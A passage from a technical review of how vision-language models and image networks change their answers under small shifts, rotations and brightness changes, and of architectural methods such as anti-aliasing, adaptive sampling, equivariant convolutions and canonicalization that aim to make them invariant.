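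As with ImageNet labels, the failures cluster in a minority of pictures. They affect 17% of pictures, whereas independent failures at the same rate would affect about 40%.

Measuring only average accuracy would miss nearly all of these changes in answers. In one run on about 28,000 shifted pictures, 694 correct answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became correct, so accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points.

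Wani and colleagues conclude that larger models are no steadier. The share of pictures with at least one changed answer rose from 47% to 67% between the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3 (parameters are the weights and other numbers set in training). For cyclic shifts alone, it rose from 23% to 36%. But Rosenfeld and colleagues found the opposite in an older family, Qwen2.5-VL, where shifts affected 24% of pictures for the 3-billion-parameter model and 17% for the 7-billion-parameter one. A model can also give steady answers because it makes little use of the picture. The steadiest model that Wani and colleagues tested, with half a billion parameters, answered only 33% of the questions correctly. Greater size evidently doesn't make a model stable by itself, but these results don't show that it generally makes models less stable.

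Much stronger models still change their answers after small changes in brightness. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) made 15 random variations of each picture in a set of physics questions, changing the exposure by about half a stop, which is hard to notice. At least one variation changed the answer for 9.6% of pictures with GPT-5.5 and 21.7% with Claude Opus 4.8, although both models answered more than 90% of the original questions correctly. The rates were 48% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 62% for Gemma 3 12B. If the two closed models chose their words partly at random, some of their answers would have changed even with identical pictures. Exposure changes also don't move or rotate the picture, so the rates for shifts and rotations could be higher or lower.

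### What happens inside when the answer stays the same

Wani and colleagues also compared the internal state of Qwen3-VL-2B, taken as a vector from the language model's last layer, before and after each change. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Just before the model began an open-ended answer, the average similarity was 0.989 for cyclic shifts, 0.963 for rotations and 0.866 for written instructions.

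They compared these differences with the distance between the states for unrelated pictures. For vectors taken from the answer itself, a cyclic shift moved the state by 4% of that distance on average, a rotation by 9% and a written instruction by 78%. The paper's claim that a model can give the same answer while its internal state moves towards those of unrelated pictures therefore applies to the written instructions, not to shifts or rotations.

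These averages seem to include pictures whose answers changed, but for shifts that happened in only about 6% of cases. The spread was several times larger than the average, so the internal state must have changed much more for a few pictures than for most. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the internal state stayed the same, although for most shifted pictures it nearly did.

### How much rotation lowers accuracy

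Rotation was already a serious problem for image classifiers before vision-language models existed. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested each picture under 775 combinations of rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's width and height. A ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76% on the original pictures to 31% in the worst case. On the smaller pictures of CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 93% to 3%.

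Training on randomly rotated and shifted copies raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet only to 34%. Engstrom and colleagues did better by drawing ten random transformations of each image at each training step and training on the most damaging one. Combined with a vote over several transformed copies at inference, this raised worst-case accuracy to up to 56%.

Vision-language models also change their answers when an image is rotated. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that a 30° rotation in one direction or the other changed GPT-4o's answer for 15% of images and Gemini 2.0 Flash's for 16%. Much smaller angles can be enough. Jung and colleagues rotated medical images by 1.5° to 4°, trying random angles until the answer changed and usually stopping after 15 failed attempts. The answer changed for 57% of images with Qwen3-VL-8B and 63% with Gemma 3 12B. These are worst-case figures for fairly small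 models on difficult questions.

### Recognising that a picture is rotated

A model must keep information about orientation to recognise that a picture is rotated. Giving the same answer about the rotated picture instead requires invariance, and a fully invariant representation would discard that information. A low score on recognising rotation is therefore not evidence that a model's other answers change when pictures are rotated.

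Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, tested models on pairs of pictures. In half of the pairs, the second picture was the first one rotated by 90°, 180° or 270°. In the other half, it was a rotated version of a different picture. They asked models to pick the main object from a list of seven and, separately, to say whether rotating the first picture could produce the second. Random guessing would score 50% on the second question.

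| Model | Naming, photos | Recognising rotation, photos | Recognising rotation, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 50.3% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100% | 77.7% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 92.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 99.5% | 92.3% |

Qwen3-VL-8B named every object but answered "no" to almost every question about rotation. GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect at both tasks on photographs. The naming scores are weaker evidence of invariance than they look, because the input included the original picture alongside the rotated one, so the model could have named the object from the original.

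Scores fell on letters and symbols rotated by 10° to 90°. GPT-5.2 recognised 53% of rotated printed English letters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 79%. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models depend on knowing what the object is and lack a general grasp of geometry. The drop from photographs to sketches supports this, since the angles were the same. But GPT-5.2's overall accuracy was almost the same on printed English (74%) as on characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare (76%), so familiarity does not explain its errors well. Misunderstanding the task may explain part of the failure. Two worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-5.2's recognition of rotated Malayalam letters from 34% to 85%, with only slightly more false alarms. The examples did not help Gemini.

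Judging the orientation of a single picture is harder. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) showed models one photograph at a time and asked whether it had been rotated 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° counter-clockwise. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 50 photographs. Guessing would give 25%.

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
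| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |

The human scores are slightly inflated, because Niu and colleagues discarded photographs that at least two of their three evaluators got wrong. Even so, the gap between people and models is large for sideways pictures. GPT-5's scores at 90° and 270° average 50%, which is what a model would get if it always noticed that a picture was sideways but guessed the direction. GPT-4o's errors fit this explanation, because it mostly confused these two angles with each other. GPT-5.2's near-perfect score in the pair test doesn't contradict these results, because that test didn't require models to say which way a picture had turned.

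Niu and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 rotated photographs from another collection. Accuracy at 180° rose to about 80%, but accuracy at 90° and 270° fluctuated, and each gain at one angle came with a loss at the other. A form of symmetrization worked better. They rotated each picture four ways, asked GPT-4o about each version, subtracted the added angle from each answer, and took a vote. Accuracy was then between 80% and 88% at every angle.

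Predicting the result of a rotation is harder still, at least for small models. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on pictures of strings that become other readable strings when rotated 180 degrees, as a 6 becomes a 9. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, read 99% of the strings correctly in both positions. When it saw only the original picture, it correctly predicted the rotated string 0.3% of the time, and the best of the nine models did so 6% of the time. Models also had trouble when they received the strings as text, so the difficulty is not purely visual.

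### Are the changed answers really failures?

One objection is that many answers change because two options were nearly tied, so any disturbance might change the answer. There is good evidence for part of this. In tests by Jung and colleagues, changes in contrast flipped about as many answers to medical questions as small rotations did. Different models also tend to fail on the same pictures, which may be harder or more ambiguous than the rest. Of the 41 pictures on which GPT-5.5 changed its answer, Qwen3-VL-8B also changed its answer on 31, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

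Near-ties also occur where the model's reasoning about the altered picture diverges from its reasoning about the original. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a next token, and Jung and colleagues looked for the tokens at which the two pictures led to different choices. At 93% of these tokens, the probabilities of the two most likely choices were within 30 percentage points of each other, compared with 12% of the other tokens. But the model's confidence on the original picture hardly predicted whether its answer would flip. A slight preference for one word early in its reasoning can lead to a different conclusion, even when the model started out confident.

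Some flips involve large changes in probability rather than near-ties between two answers. Rosenfeld and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies. It answered "yes", but shifting the picture by two pixels changed the answer to "no". Across small shifts, the probability made large jumps instead of staying around 50%. Even when a flip comes from a near-tie, at least one of the two answers is wrong if the correct answer has not changed.

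Cropping can also remove information that the model might need, but this can explain little of the result for one-pixel shifts. Shifman and Weiss kept the whole object in view, and each shift replaced at most one of the image's 224 columns and one of its 224 rows. Cyclic shifts remove nothing, but they create an artificial seam where opposite edges meet. Neither method is a perfect test, but cyclic shifts flipped answers on about as many pictures as padding and cropping did, despite their different flaws.

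The objection is stronger for rotation. Photographs are usually upright, so a model that uses orientation as evidence will do better on ordinary pictures. Rotation may also change the correct answer to some questions, such as "Is the squirrel climbing up?", an example from Rosenfeld and colleagues. To check whether changes to the correct answer could explain their results, Wani and colleagues blurred and compressed 100 pictures, which cannot move any object. Blurring flipped 8.0% of answers and compression flipped 7.4%, so the model is unstable even when the correct answer is fixed. The test doesn't show how many of the flips under rotation were justified.

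Documents are a better test, since tilting a page does not change what is written on it. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that a 30° tilt changed an answer from Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 26% of document pictures, compared with 14% on a collection of general questions.

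## How well do anti-aliasing and related redesigns restore shift invariance?

A CNN that never subsamples avoids most of these failures but takes too much computation on large images, so researchers have looked for ways to subsample without losing shift invariance. They first tried blurring, which adds little computation and helps slightly. Later designs guarantee exact invariance to cyclic shifts, but some need several times as much computation.

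### Blurring before subsampling

Early CNNs shrank their feature maps by averaging neighbouring values, which blurs them slightly. Designers later switched to max-pooling because it gave better accuracy, and they treated blurring and max-pooling as alternatives. Zhang combined them by inserting a blur between taking the maximum and subsampling. The blurring and subsampling steps together are called BlurPool.

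In the max-pooling example, taking the maximum at every position gave 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. A blur with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ turns this into 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, and then the pattern repeats. Keeping every second value gives:

- Original: 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1.
- Moved by one step: 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75.

The two outputs still differ, but their averages now agree.

The same repair works for a convolution with a stride of two. The layer applies its filter at every position, then the activation function, then the blur, and finally drops every second value.

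Zhang added blurring to nine standard networks, trained them on ImageNet, and checked how often each gave two random crops of the same photograph the same label. The strongest blur raised this consistency in all nine, by 1.3 to 4.3 percentage points. For ResNet-50, consistency rose from 89.2% to 91.3%, whereas doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6 points. Accuracy also improved, from 76.2% to 77.0% for ResNet-50, which surprised Zhang because blurring discards information.

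The blur adds little computation. On small images, the widest filter added 12% to the running time of a VGG network. The blur also works better when it stays fixed during training. Training rewards correct labels but does not specifically reward stable ones, and when Zhang let a network on CIFAR-10 adjust its own blur, accuracy held but consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%.

The blurred ResNet-50 still gave different labels to the two images in almost 9% of the pairs. Some of these changes may come from the first strided convolution, which Zhang did not change because applying it at every position of a full-size image would take too much computation. Others come from the activation functions, which can undo the blur's effect.

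### Choosing the sampling grid from the image

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, made subsampling exactly consistent without blurring. A layer with a stride of two can keep either the even-numbered or the odd-numbered positions in each direction, which gives four possible grids in an image. A standard layer always keeps the same grid. When the image moves by one pixel, the four sets of values stay the same, but each moves to a different grid.

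Chaman and Dokmanić's method, adaptive polyphase sampling, keeps the grid with the largest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the grid's squared values. In the max-pooling example, one grid holds 0, 1, 0, 1 and the other holds 1, 1, 1, 1. The grid of ones has the larger norm, so the layer outputs ones whether or not the signal has shifted.

With this repair, the values kept from the original and the moved image are identical apart from a possible shift, so an activation function cannot undo it as it can undo the effect of a blur. Every later layer also receives the same map up to a shift, and global average pooling removes the shift at the end. The network is therefore invariant for any weights, even untrained ones.

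The proof requires cyclic shifts by whole pixels, filters that wrap around the edges of the image, and no ties between grids for the largest norm. Chaman and Dokmanić found such ties in at most ten of 50,000 ImageNet pictures. Image size matters more, because a stride of two does not evenly divide a map with an odd number of columns. On CIFAR-10 pictures cropped to 30 by 30 pixels, which produce such maps, consistency was 98.1% instead of 100%.

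Chaman and Dokmanić trained several versions of ResNet-18 on ImageNet without shifted copies of the training images, then tested them with cyclic shifts of up to 32 pixels. Consistency was 80.4% for the standard network, 87.9% with the strongest blur and 100% with adaptive sampling. Accuracy was about 65% for the standard network and 67% with either the blur or adaptive sampling. This gain in accuracy may depend on leaving shifted copies out of training, because on CIFAR-10, networks with and without adaptive sampling were about equally accurate when training included shifted copies.

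The guarantee also holds for unfamiliar pictures. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test pictures upside down, consistency fell to 84.9% for a ResNet-18 trained on shifted copies and to 89.2% for one that used blurring. Consistency stayed at 100% for the network with adaptive sampling, although it labelled only 45% of the pictures correctly.

Computing the norms raised the time for one image from 8.2 to 11.9 milliseconds. A more serious limitation is that a moving camera rarely shifts a picture by a whole number of pixels. A half-pixel shift produces new pixel values, so no grid holds the same numbers as before.

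### Removing aliasing from the activation functions

*Alias-Free Convnets* extends the guarantee to fractions of a pixel. The paper defines a half-pixel shift by using the sampling theorem to reconstruct a smooth curve from the pixel values, moving the curve half a pixel and sampling it again. A network is invariant to such shifts if all its maps behave like samples of smooth curves, which requires that no layer create aliasing.

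For the strides, the design uses a Fourier transform, which splits a map into waves, and deletes every wave that the coarser grid cannot represent. The activation functions need more work, because ReLU and its usual substitutes create arbitrarily fine detail. The design replaces them with a quadratic, a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², whose coefficients the network learns. Each activation then takes four steps:

1. Resample the map on a finer grid.
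2. Apply the quadratic to every value.
3. Delete the waves that are too fine for the original grid.
4. Return to the original grid.

A grid twice as fine could represent every frequency that squaring creates, but one 1.5 times as fine is enough because the aliasing on it affects only frequencies that step 3 deletes. In general, a polynomial of degree d needs a grid (d + 1)/2 times as fine.

The test network, ConvNeXt, needed two more changes. Its normalisation layers rescale the values at each position by a different amount, which causes aliasing, so the redesign uses one scale for the whole layer. Its first stride comes before any activation function, so filtering there has the same effect as blurring the photograph, and it reduced accuracy to 79.0%. Adding an activation function before the filter brought accuracy back to 81.5%.

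The table compares three versions of ConvNeXt on ImageNet, using cyclic shifts of up to about 31 pixels. Training times are for eight graphics processors.

| Version of ConvNeXt | Accuracy | Worst case, whole-pixel shifts | Worst case, half-pixel steps | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.1% | 76.6% | 73.7% | 84 hours |
| Adaptive sampling | 82.1% | 82.1% | 79.7% | 93 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 418 hours |

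The alias-free network loses about one percentage point of accuracy, but none of these shifts lowers it further. Adaptive sampling is the better choice if only whole-pixel shifts matter. In another test, with shifts of various fractions of a pixel, adaptive sampling's worst-case accuracy was 76.3%, slightly below the standard network's 77.8%.

The paper's sequence of changes also shows how much the activation functions matter. Consistency was 97% with every change except the finer grid in step 1, and adding that grid raised it to 100%.

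The redesigned network takes five times as long to train as the standard one, and more than six times as long to label an image (9.2 milliseconds instead of 1.4). Better code might make it faster. Karras and colleagues, whose image generator uses a similar step, reported that custom code made its training about ten times faster.

### Attention that moves with the image

Michaeli and Soudry applied the same approach to vision transformers, where attention causes an additional problem. Standard attention uses tables of queries (Q), keys (K) and values (V), each with one row per token and one column per feature. It multiplies Q by Kᵀ, which is K with its rows and columns swapped, to get a score for every pair of tokens. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights, which the layer uses to average the rows of V.

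If the image shifts by a whole patch, the attention scores shift with the tokens. But a one-pixel shift changes the values in Q and K, and softmax, like ReLU, can create detail too fine for the token grid to represent.

Multiplying K and V first avoids this. The product KᵀV has one entry for each pair of features instead of each pair of tokens:

(KᵀV)ᵢⱼ = Σₙ Kₙᵢ Vₙⱼ,

where the sum runs over all token positions n. A shift by whole tokens puts the terms of this sum in a different order and leaves the total unchanged. For a fractional shift, think of column i of K and column j of V as sums of waves. The shift moves each wave in K by the same amount as the matching wave in V. The total depends only on how the two sets of waves line up with each other, so it again stays the same.

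KᵀV does not change when the input shifts, so the network can apply any function to it, even a softmax, and the result will still be invariant. Multiplying Q by this result mixes the columns of Q in the same proportions whatever the shift, so the output shifts exactly as Q does. Michaeli and Soudry built their network on XCiT, an existing vision transformer whose attention already has this property. XCiT uses KᵀQ instead of KᵀV and multiplies V by the result.

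The argument assumes that Q, K and V themselves move correctly with the image, which requires changes elsewhere in the network:

- **Patches.** With a single stride of 16, an anti-aliasing filter would have to delete most of the picture's fine detail. XCiT reaches the same patch size through several convolutions with smaller strides, and Michaeli and Soudry put a milder filter before each subsampling step.
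- **Position encodings.** They removed these. In a separate test, the removal slightly improved accuracy.
- **Activation functions.** These run on a finer grid, as in the alias-free CNN.
- **Normalisation and borders.** Each normalisation layer uses a single scale, and filters wrap around the edges.

The invariance is still not exact because the network keeps GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. Replacing GELU with polynomials raised consistency to nearly 100% but cut accuracy from 70.4% to 65.8%.

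The table gives the ImageNet results for XCiT-Nano, the smaller of the two sizes tested, under cyclic shifts. The worst-case tests allow shifts of up to six pixels in whole-pixel steps, or up to three pixels in half-pixel steps.

| Version of XCiT-Nano | Accuracy | Consistency, half-pixel shifts | Worst case, whole-pixel steps | Worst case, half-pixel steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.4% | 82.0% | 50.9% | 52.9% |
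| Adaptive sampling | 68.4% | 87.5% | 68.4% | 62.9% |
| Alias-free | 70.5% | 98.7% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

More than a quarter of the pictures that the standard network labels correctly are mislabeled after some whole-pixel shift, compared with less than 1% for the alias-free version. Unlike the alias-free CNN, this alias-free network loses almost no accuracy on ImageNet. The larger XCiT-Small scored 82.0% before the redesign and 81.8% after it. The redesign reduced accuracy more when Michaeli and Soudry trained XCiT-Small from scratch on smaller datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small pictures, the redesigned version scored 83.4% and the standard version 85.3%.

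Training XCiT-Small took 69 hours for the standard version, 98 hours with adaptive sampling and 487 hours for the alias-free version. Michaeli and Soudry attribute the increase mainly to the Fourier transforms that move maps between grids. XCiT-Small has only 26 million parameters, so a sevenfold increase would add far more computation for a large model.

### Averaging over patch grids

Ercan averaged the outputs of DINOv2 and DINOv3 over four positions of the patch grid, using a method called Phase Marginalization that needs no training. If patches are P pixels wide, the grid starts at offsets (0, 0), (0, P/2), (P/2, 0) and (P/2, P/2).

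The gains are mostly small, as in the scene-labelling tests described earlier. The largest was in matching points between two pictures of the same scene, where DINOv2's accuracy rose from 24.4% to 28.2%, though DINOv3's rose only from 39.0% to 40.0%. Averaging has to come late. When Ercan averaged the patches before the transformer instead of the outputs after it, DINOv3's score on street scenes fell from 51.9% to 44.5%.

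Four passes take 4.2 times as long as one. Sixteen take almost 17 times as long as one and improved the score on street scenes by only 0.05 points more than four did.

Phase Marginalization symmetrizes over only a small part of the orbit, so it does not make the model equivariant. With 16-pixel patches, it uses four of the grid's 256 possible positions, and moving the image by one pixel replaces those four with four others. Even averaging over all 256 would not give exact equivariance in a model with ordinary position encodings, because its output can change when the image moves by a whole patch. Ercan's tests mainly measured accuracy, so they provide little evidence of how much the averaged output still changes when an image moves.

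### Why the guarantees weaken when the camera moves

The exact guarantees for adaptive sampling and the alias-free CNN apply only to cyclic shifts. Moving an object across a uniform background looks the same as a cyclic shift, and so does turning a camera that captures a full 360° panorama. Usually, though, a camera movement changes what is in the frame. *Alias-Free Convnets* points out that no network can guarantee a stable answer to every such movement, because the object may leave the frame.

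Small movements that keep the object in view can also change the answer. Filters near the edge receive new pixels, and the difference spreads inwards. With adaptive sampling, the new pixels also affect the norms, so they could change which grid is chosen when two grids have nearly equal norms.

Chaman and Dokmanić tested this on CIFAR-10 with shifts of up to three pixels. For the realistic shifts, they added a black border to each picture, cropped it at a random position back to its original size, and used networks with ordinary zero padding. The table shows ResNet-18's consistency.

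| Version of ResNet-18 | Cyclic shifts | Realistic shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| Strongest blur | 98.2% | 95.1% |
| Adaptive sampling | 100% | 95.1% |
| Adaptive sampling and strongest blur | 100% | 96.3% |

Under realistic shifts, adaptive sampling did no better than blurring in this network. Of the three other networks, it did better in two and worse in one. Combining the methods worked better than either alone in all four networks, so they seem to address partly different problems.

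The alias-free designs keep more of their advantage. In its creators' tests, the alias-free CNN's worst-case accuracy when the crop moved by up to ten pixels was 2.9 points higher than that of the standard ConvNeXt with wrap-around filters and 2.0 points higher than with adaptive sampling. It had no lead for one-pixel movements, probably because its accuracy before any shift is a point lower. Michaeli and Soudry found a similar pattern with XCiT-Small. Its alias-free version had higher worst-case accuracy under crop shifts than the other two versions and three other vision transformers.

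### Selecting a crop before the network sees the picture

Shifman and Weiss designed a method for realistic shifts that works with any existing classifier. Robust Inference by Crop Selection is a form of canonicalization. It takes a picture of n by n pixels and passes only one square of k by k pixels to the network:

1. Give every possible square a score, using a fixed formula that depends only on the pixels inside it.
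2. Discard the squares at the edge of the picture and those that do not score higher than all eight of their neighbours.
3. Pass the highest-scoring square that remains to the network.

After a small camera movement, most of the same squares are still in the picture, with the same scores. If the formula selects the same square, the network receives exactly the same pixels and gives the same answer. The formula does not have to find the object. One version that Shifman and Weiss tested multiplies the pixels by fixed random numbers and scrambles the total. Another uses the "Mexican hat", a simple filter that responds to large spots.

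A counting argument gives the guarantee. Let m = n − k + 1 be the number of positions that the square can take along each side, and consider all versions of the picture shifted by up to Δ pixels in each direction. Together they contain (m + 2Δ)² different squares, and (m − 2Δ)² of these appear in every version. If the best square of all is one that appears in every version, every version selects it. Assuming that the best square is equally likely to be anywhere, the probability that no shift changes the answer is at least

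((m − 2Δ) / (m + 2Δ))².

For squares of 150 pixels in a picture of 256 pixels, m is 107, so the bound for one-pixel shifts is (105/109)², or about 93%. The bound holds on average over pictures, not for each one. The strip just outside the frame might contain part of a square with a higher score, and nobody can rule that out from the picture alone.

Smaller squares give a stronger bound but contain less of the scene. Shifman and Weiss would expect no loss of accuracy with squares of 224 pixels from pictures of 256, the sizes that ImageNet classifiers normally use, but the bound would then be only 78%. In their experiments, they used squares of 140 pixels from pictures of 224, which gives a bound of 91% for one-pixel shifts and 42% for shifts of up to nine pixels.

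Shifman and Weiss also adapted the method to cyclic shifts by letting the squares wrap around the edges. Every shifted version of an image then contains the same squares, so the invariance is exact for whole-pixel shifts. DINOv2 loses almost no accuracy on ImageNet with this change (83.9% instead of 84.1%). Shifman and Weiss list the alias-free CNN at 82.1% in the same comparison, but that figure matches the adaptive-sampling network's score. The alias-free network scored 81.0%.

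For realistic shifts, they used the same 1,000 photographs and tests as in their study of current models. The table shows the share of photographs whose label, or whose nearest neighbour, stayed the same under every allowed shift. The crop-selection rows use the Mexican hat filter.

| Network | Accuracy | Same label, one pixel | Same neighbour, one pixel | Same label, up to nine pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
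| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3% | 89.8% | 59.2% | 75.2% |
| Alias-free ConvNeXt | 74.9% | 97.3% | 89.8% | 87.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T with crop selection | 72.9% | 97.9% | 94.3% | 83.0% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 93.5% | 62.4% | 84.2% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.4% | 98.8% | 95.1% | 89.5% |

The alias-free network does far better than the standard ConvNeXt-T on shifts that its proof of shift invariance does not cover. But moving the camera by one pixel can still change the nearest neighbour for about 10% of photographs, whereas a cyclic shift of any size should change none.

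Crop selection is slightly more stable than the alias-free network for one-pixel shifts. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the alias-free network keeps the same label for more images than ConvNeXt-T with crop selection. This is probably because crop selection can select a new square from a distant part of the picture, which abruptly changes the network's input.

Crop selection reduced accuracy by 5.4 points for ConvNeXt-T but by only 1.7 for DINOv2, which seems less affected by seeing only part of an image. For someone who already has a large model, it requires by far the least computation of the methods with a guarantee, since it needs no training and only one pass through the network. Its guarantee covers only whole-pixel shifts. A half-pixel shift changes the pixel values inside every square, so the scores change too and the method may select a different region. Even if it selects the same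 region, the network receives different pixel values.

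## How is rotation symmetry built into a network, and where does it still break?

When an image shifts, a convolution's output shifts with it, so fixes for shifts only have to stop other layers from breaking this property. Convolution has no such property for rotation. A filter that responds to horizontal edges misses the same edges after a quarter turn makes them vertical. An ordinary CNN can learn another filter for vertical edges, but nothing in its design makes that filter a rotated copy of the first.

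### One filter in four orientations

*Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) builds in rotation symmetry by applying each filter in four orientations, a quarter turn apart. For example, a filter might add up the top row of a two-by-two patch of pixels and ignore the bottom row. After one counter-clockwise quarter turn it adds up the left column, after two the bottom row, and after three the right column.

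Suppose a patch has 5 and 3 in its top row and 1 and 0 in its bottom row. A counter-clockwise quarter turn puts 3 and 0 in the top row and 5 and 1 in the bottom row. The four versions of the filter respond as follows.

| | Top row | Left column | Bottom row | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original patch | 8 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Turned patch | 3 | 8 | 6 | 1 |

The turned patch gives the same four numbers, each moved one place to the right, with the last moving to the front. On a whole image, the filter produces four maps instead of four numbers. A quarter turn of the image rotates every map and moves it to the next orientation's place, so the layer is equivariant.

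The next layer receives four maps for each feature, so its filters have four slices. To turn such a filter, the network rotates each slice and also moves it to the next place. One formula covers all of this:

(f ⋆ ψ)(g) = Σₕ f(h) ψ(g⁻¹h),

where f is the input, ψ is the filter, and g and h stand for combinations of a shift and a quarter turn. With shifts alone, this is ordinary convolution. The proof of equivariance puts the terms of the sum in a different order, as the proof for symmetrization does.

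To get an invariant answer, the network takes the largest of the four responses at each position, which is 8 for both patches above, and then pools over positions. It should take this maximum only after the last convolution, because doing so discards how each stroke is turned, and later layers need that information to detect whether the strokes fit together. Cohen and Welling tested three networks on rotated MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits at random angles. The ordinary CNN misclassified 5.03% of the digits, a network that pooled over orientations after every layer misclassified 3.21%, and one that pooled over them only after the last convolution misclassified 2.28%. The networks had about the same number of weights, but the four orientations doubled the number of maps to compute.

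### Filters for every angle

Copying a filter at every possible angle would take infinitely many copies. A steerable filter avoids this. Suppose a filter's weight at angle φ around its centre is cos φ, multiplied by something that depends only on the distance from the centre. Turning the filter by an angle θ gives

cos(φ − θ) = cos θ cos φ + sin θ sin φ.

The turned filter is therefore a mixture of two fixed filters, one with cos φ and one with sin φ. A network can apply just these two and treat the pair of responses as an arrow. When the image turns by 10°, the arrow turns by 10° too.

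Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, work out every filter that behaves in such a predictable way. It has to satisfy

k(gx) = ρ_out(g) k(x) ρ_in(g⁻¹)

for every rotation g and every position x, measured from the filter's centre. Here k(x) is the table of weights at x, with a column for each input map and a row for each output map. The terms ρ_in(g) and ρ_out(g) describe how the rotation mixes the values of those maps at a single point. Brightness does not change when a picture turns, so for a grey picture ρ_in(g) is 1. For a pair of maps that together hold an arrow, ρ(g) turns the arrow.

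If both input and output are plain brightness maps, the equation becomes k(gx) = k(x). The weights must then be the same around each ring, so the filter can detect spots but not the direction of an edge. If the output is an arrow, the equation becomes k(gx) = g k(x), which (cos φ, sin φ) satisfies. In general, the solutions are waves that complete a whole number of cycles around the centre, and the network learns how much of each wave to use at each distance.

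Activation functions can also break rotation symmetry. Applying ReLU separately to an arrow's horizontal and vertical parts would treat left and right differently, so steerable networks typically rescale the arrow based on its length, without changing its direction. Networks that store a finite number of orientations can keep ReLU, and they may need only a few. In Weiler and Cesa's tests on rotated and mirrored digits, the error stopped falling at around 8 to 12 orientations.

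Weiler and Cesa also let designers relax the symmetry in later layers, because edges occur at every angle in a photograph but whole objects are usually upright. Some tasks require relaxed symmetry, such as telling handwritten 6s from the same digits turned upside down. In a test of this task described in *Relaxing Equivariance Constraints with Non-stationary Continuous Filters* (2022), a strictly rotation-invariant network scored 50%, the same as guessing, and a relaxed one scored 100%.

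### Rotation in vision transformers

A quarter turn of an image moves each patch to a new place and also turns the pixels inside it. *Eq.Bot* (2026), a paper on robot control, explains that for a vision transformer's tokens to reflect the turn correctly, the layer that turns patches into tokens and the position encodings would both have to change to match it. Ordinary training doesn't enforce either requirement.

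Designers can build these conditions into a network. *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (Ông and Bökman, 2026) constructs transformers for any finite group of rotations and reflections, including one with hexagonal patches for turns of 60°. Symmetric layers can also reduce computation. *Quick ViTs* (2025) uses layers that are equivariant to quarter turns and mirror images in a large vision transformer. The network scored 85.0% on ImageNet, against 84.6% for the standard version, with 61% of the arithmetic. But these networks learned their weights from scratch, so the method does not help someone who already has a trained model.

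### Making a network symmetric from outside

Symmetrization works with any trained network, but averaging over quarter turns takes four passes, and averaging over all angles would take infinitely many. *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (2021) instead averages over a small subset of the group, called a frame, which depends on the input. For a cloud of points in the plane, the frame could be the rotations that make its longest direction horizontal. There are usually two, half a turn apart. If the cloud turns, the frame turns with it, so the network still receives the same two standardised clouds and the average stays the same.

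Canonicalization uses a frame with a single element. Kaba, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariance with Learned Canonicalization Functions*, train a small network h to estimate how far an input has turned. The main network f then receives the input with that rotation undone:

F(x) = f(h(x)⁻¹x).

For this to be invariant, h has to be equivariant, so that h(gx) = g h(x). The rotation g then cancels:

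h(gx)⁻¹gx = h(x)⁻¹g⁻¹gx = h(x)⁻¹x.

For an equivariant task, a final step rotates the output back by h(x). Only h has to be constrained, and it can be small and simple, while f can be any network.

Another option is to give every rotated version of the input a score, called an energy, and choose the version with the lowest. Rotating the input doesn't change this set of versions, so any energy function works as long as only one version has the lowest energy, not counting rotations that leave the input unchanged.

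Kaba and colleagues used rotated MNIST to compare several ways of choosing the rotation. All the methods except the one in the last row turn the digit and then pass it to an ordinary CNN.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| No canonicalization | 4.90% |
| Small network with random, untrained weights | 3.91% |
| Fixed rule based on the digit's main axis | 3.35% |
| Learned, 4 orientations | 2.41% |
| Learned, 64 orientations | 1.99% |
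| Group convolution, 4 orientations | 2.28% |

The untrained network also orients inputs consistently, but not in a way that helps the classifier. More than half of the improvement comes from learning which orientation suits the classifier. Canonicalization also takes roughly the same time regardless of how many orientations it covers, whereas group convolution slows down as orientations are added.

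### What the pixel grid does to a rotation

The proofs for continuous angles treat a picture as a function defined at every point of the plane. Real pictures are made of pixels, and only quarter turns map a square grid onto itself. Rotating by any other angle requires estimating new pixel values from the old ones by interpolation.

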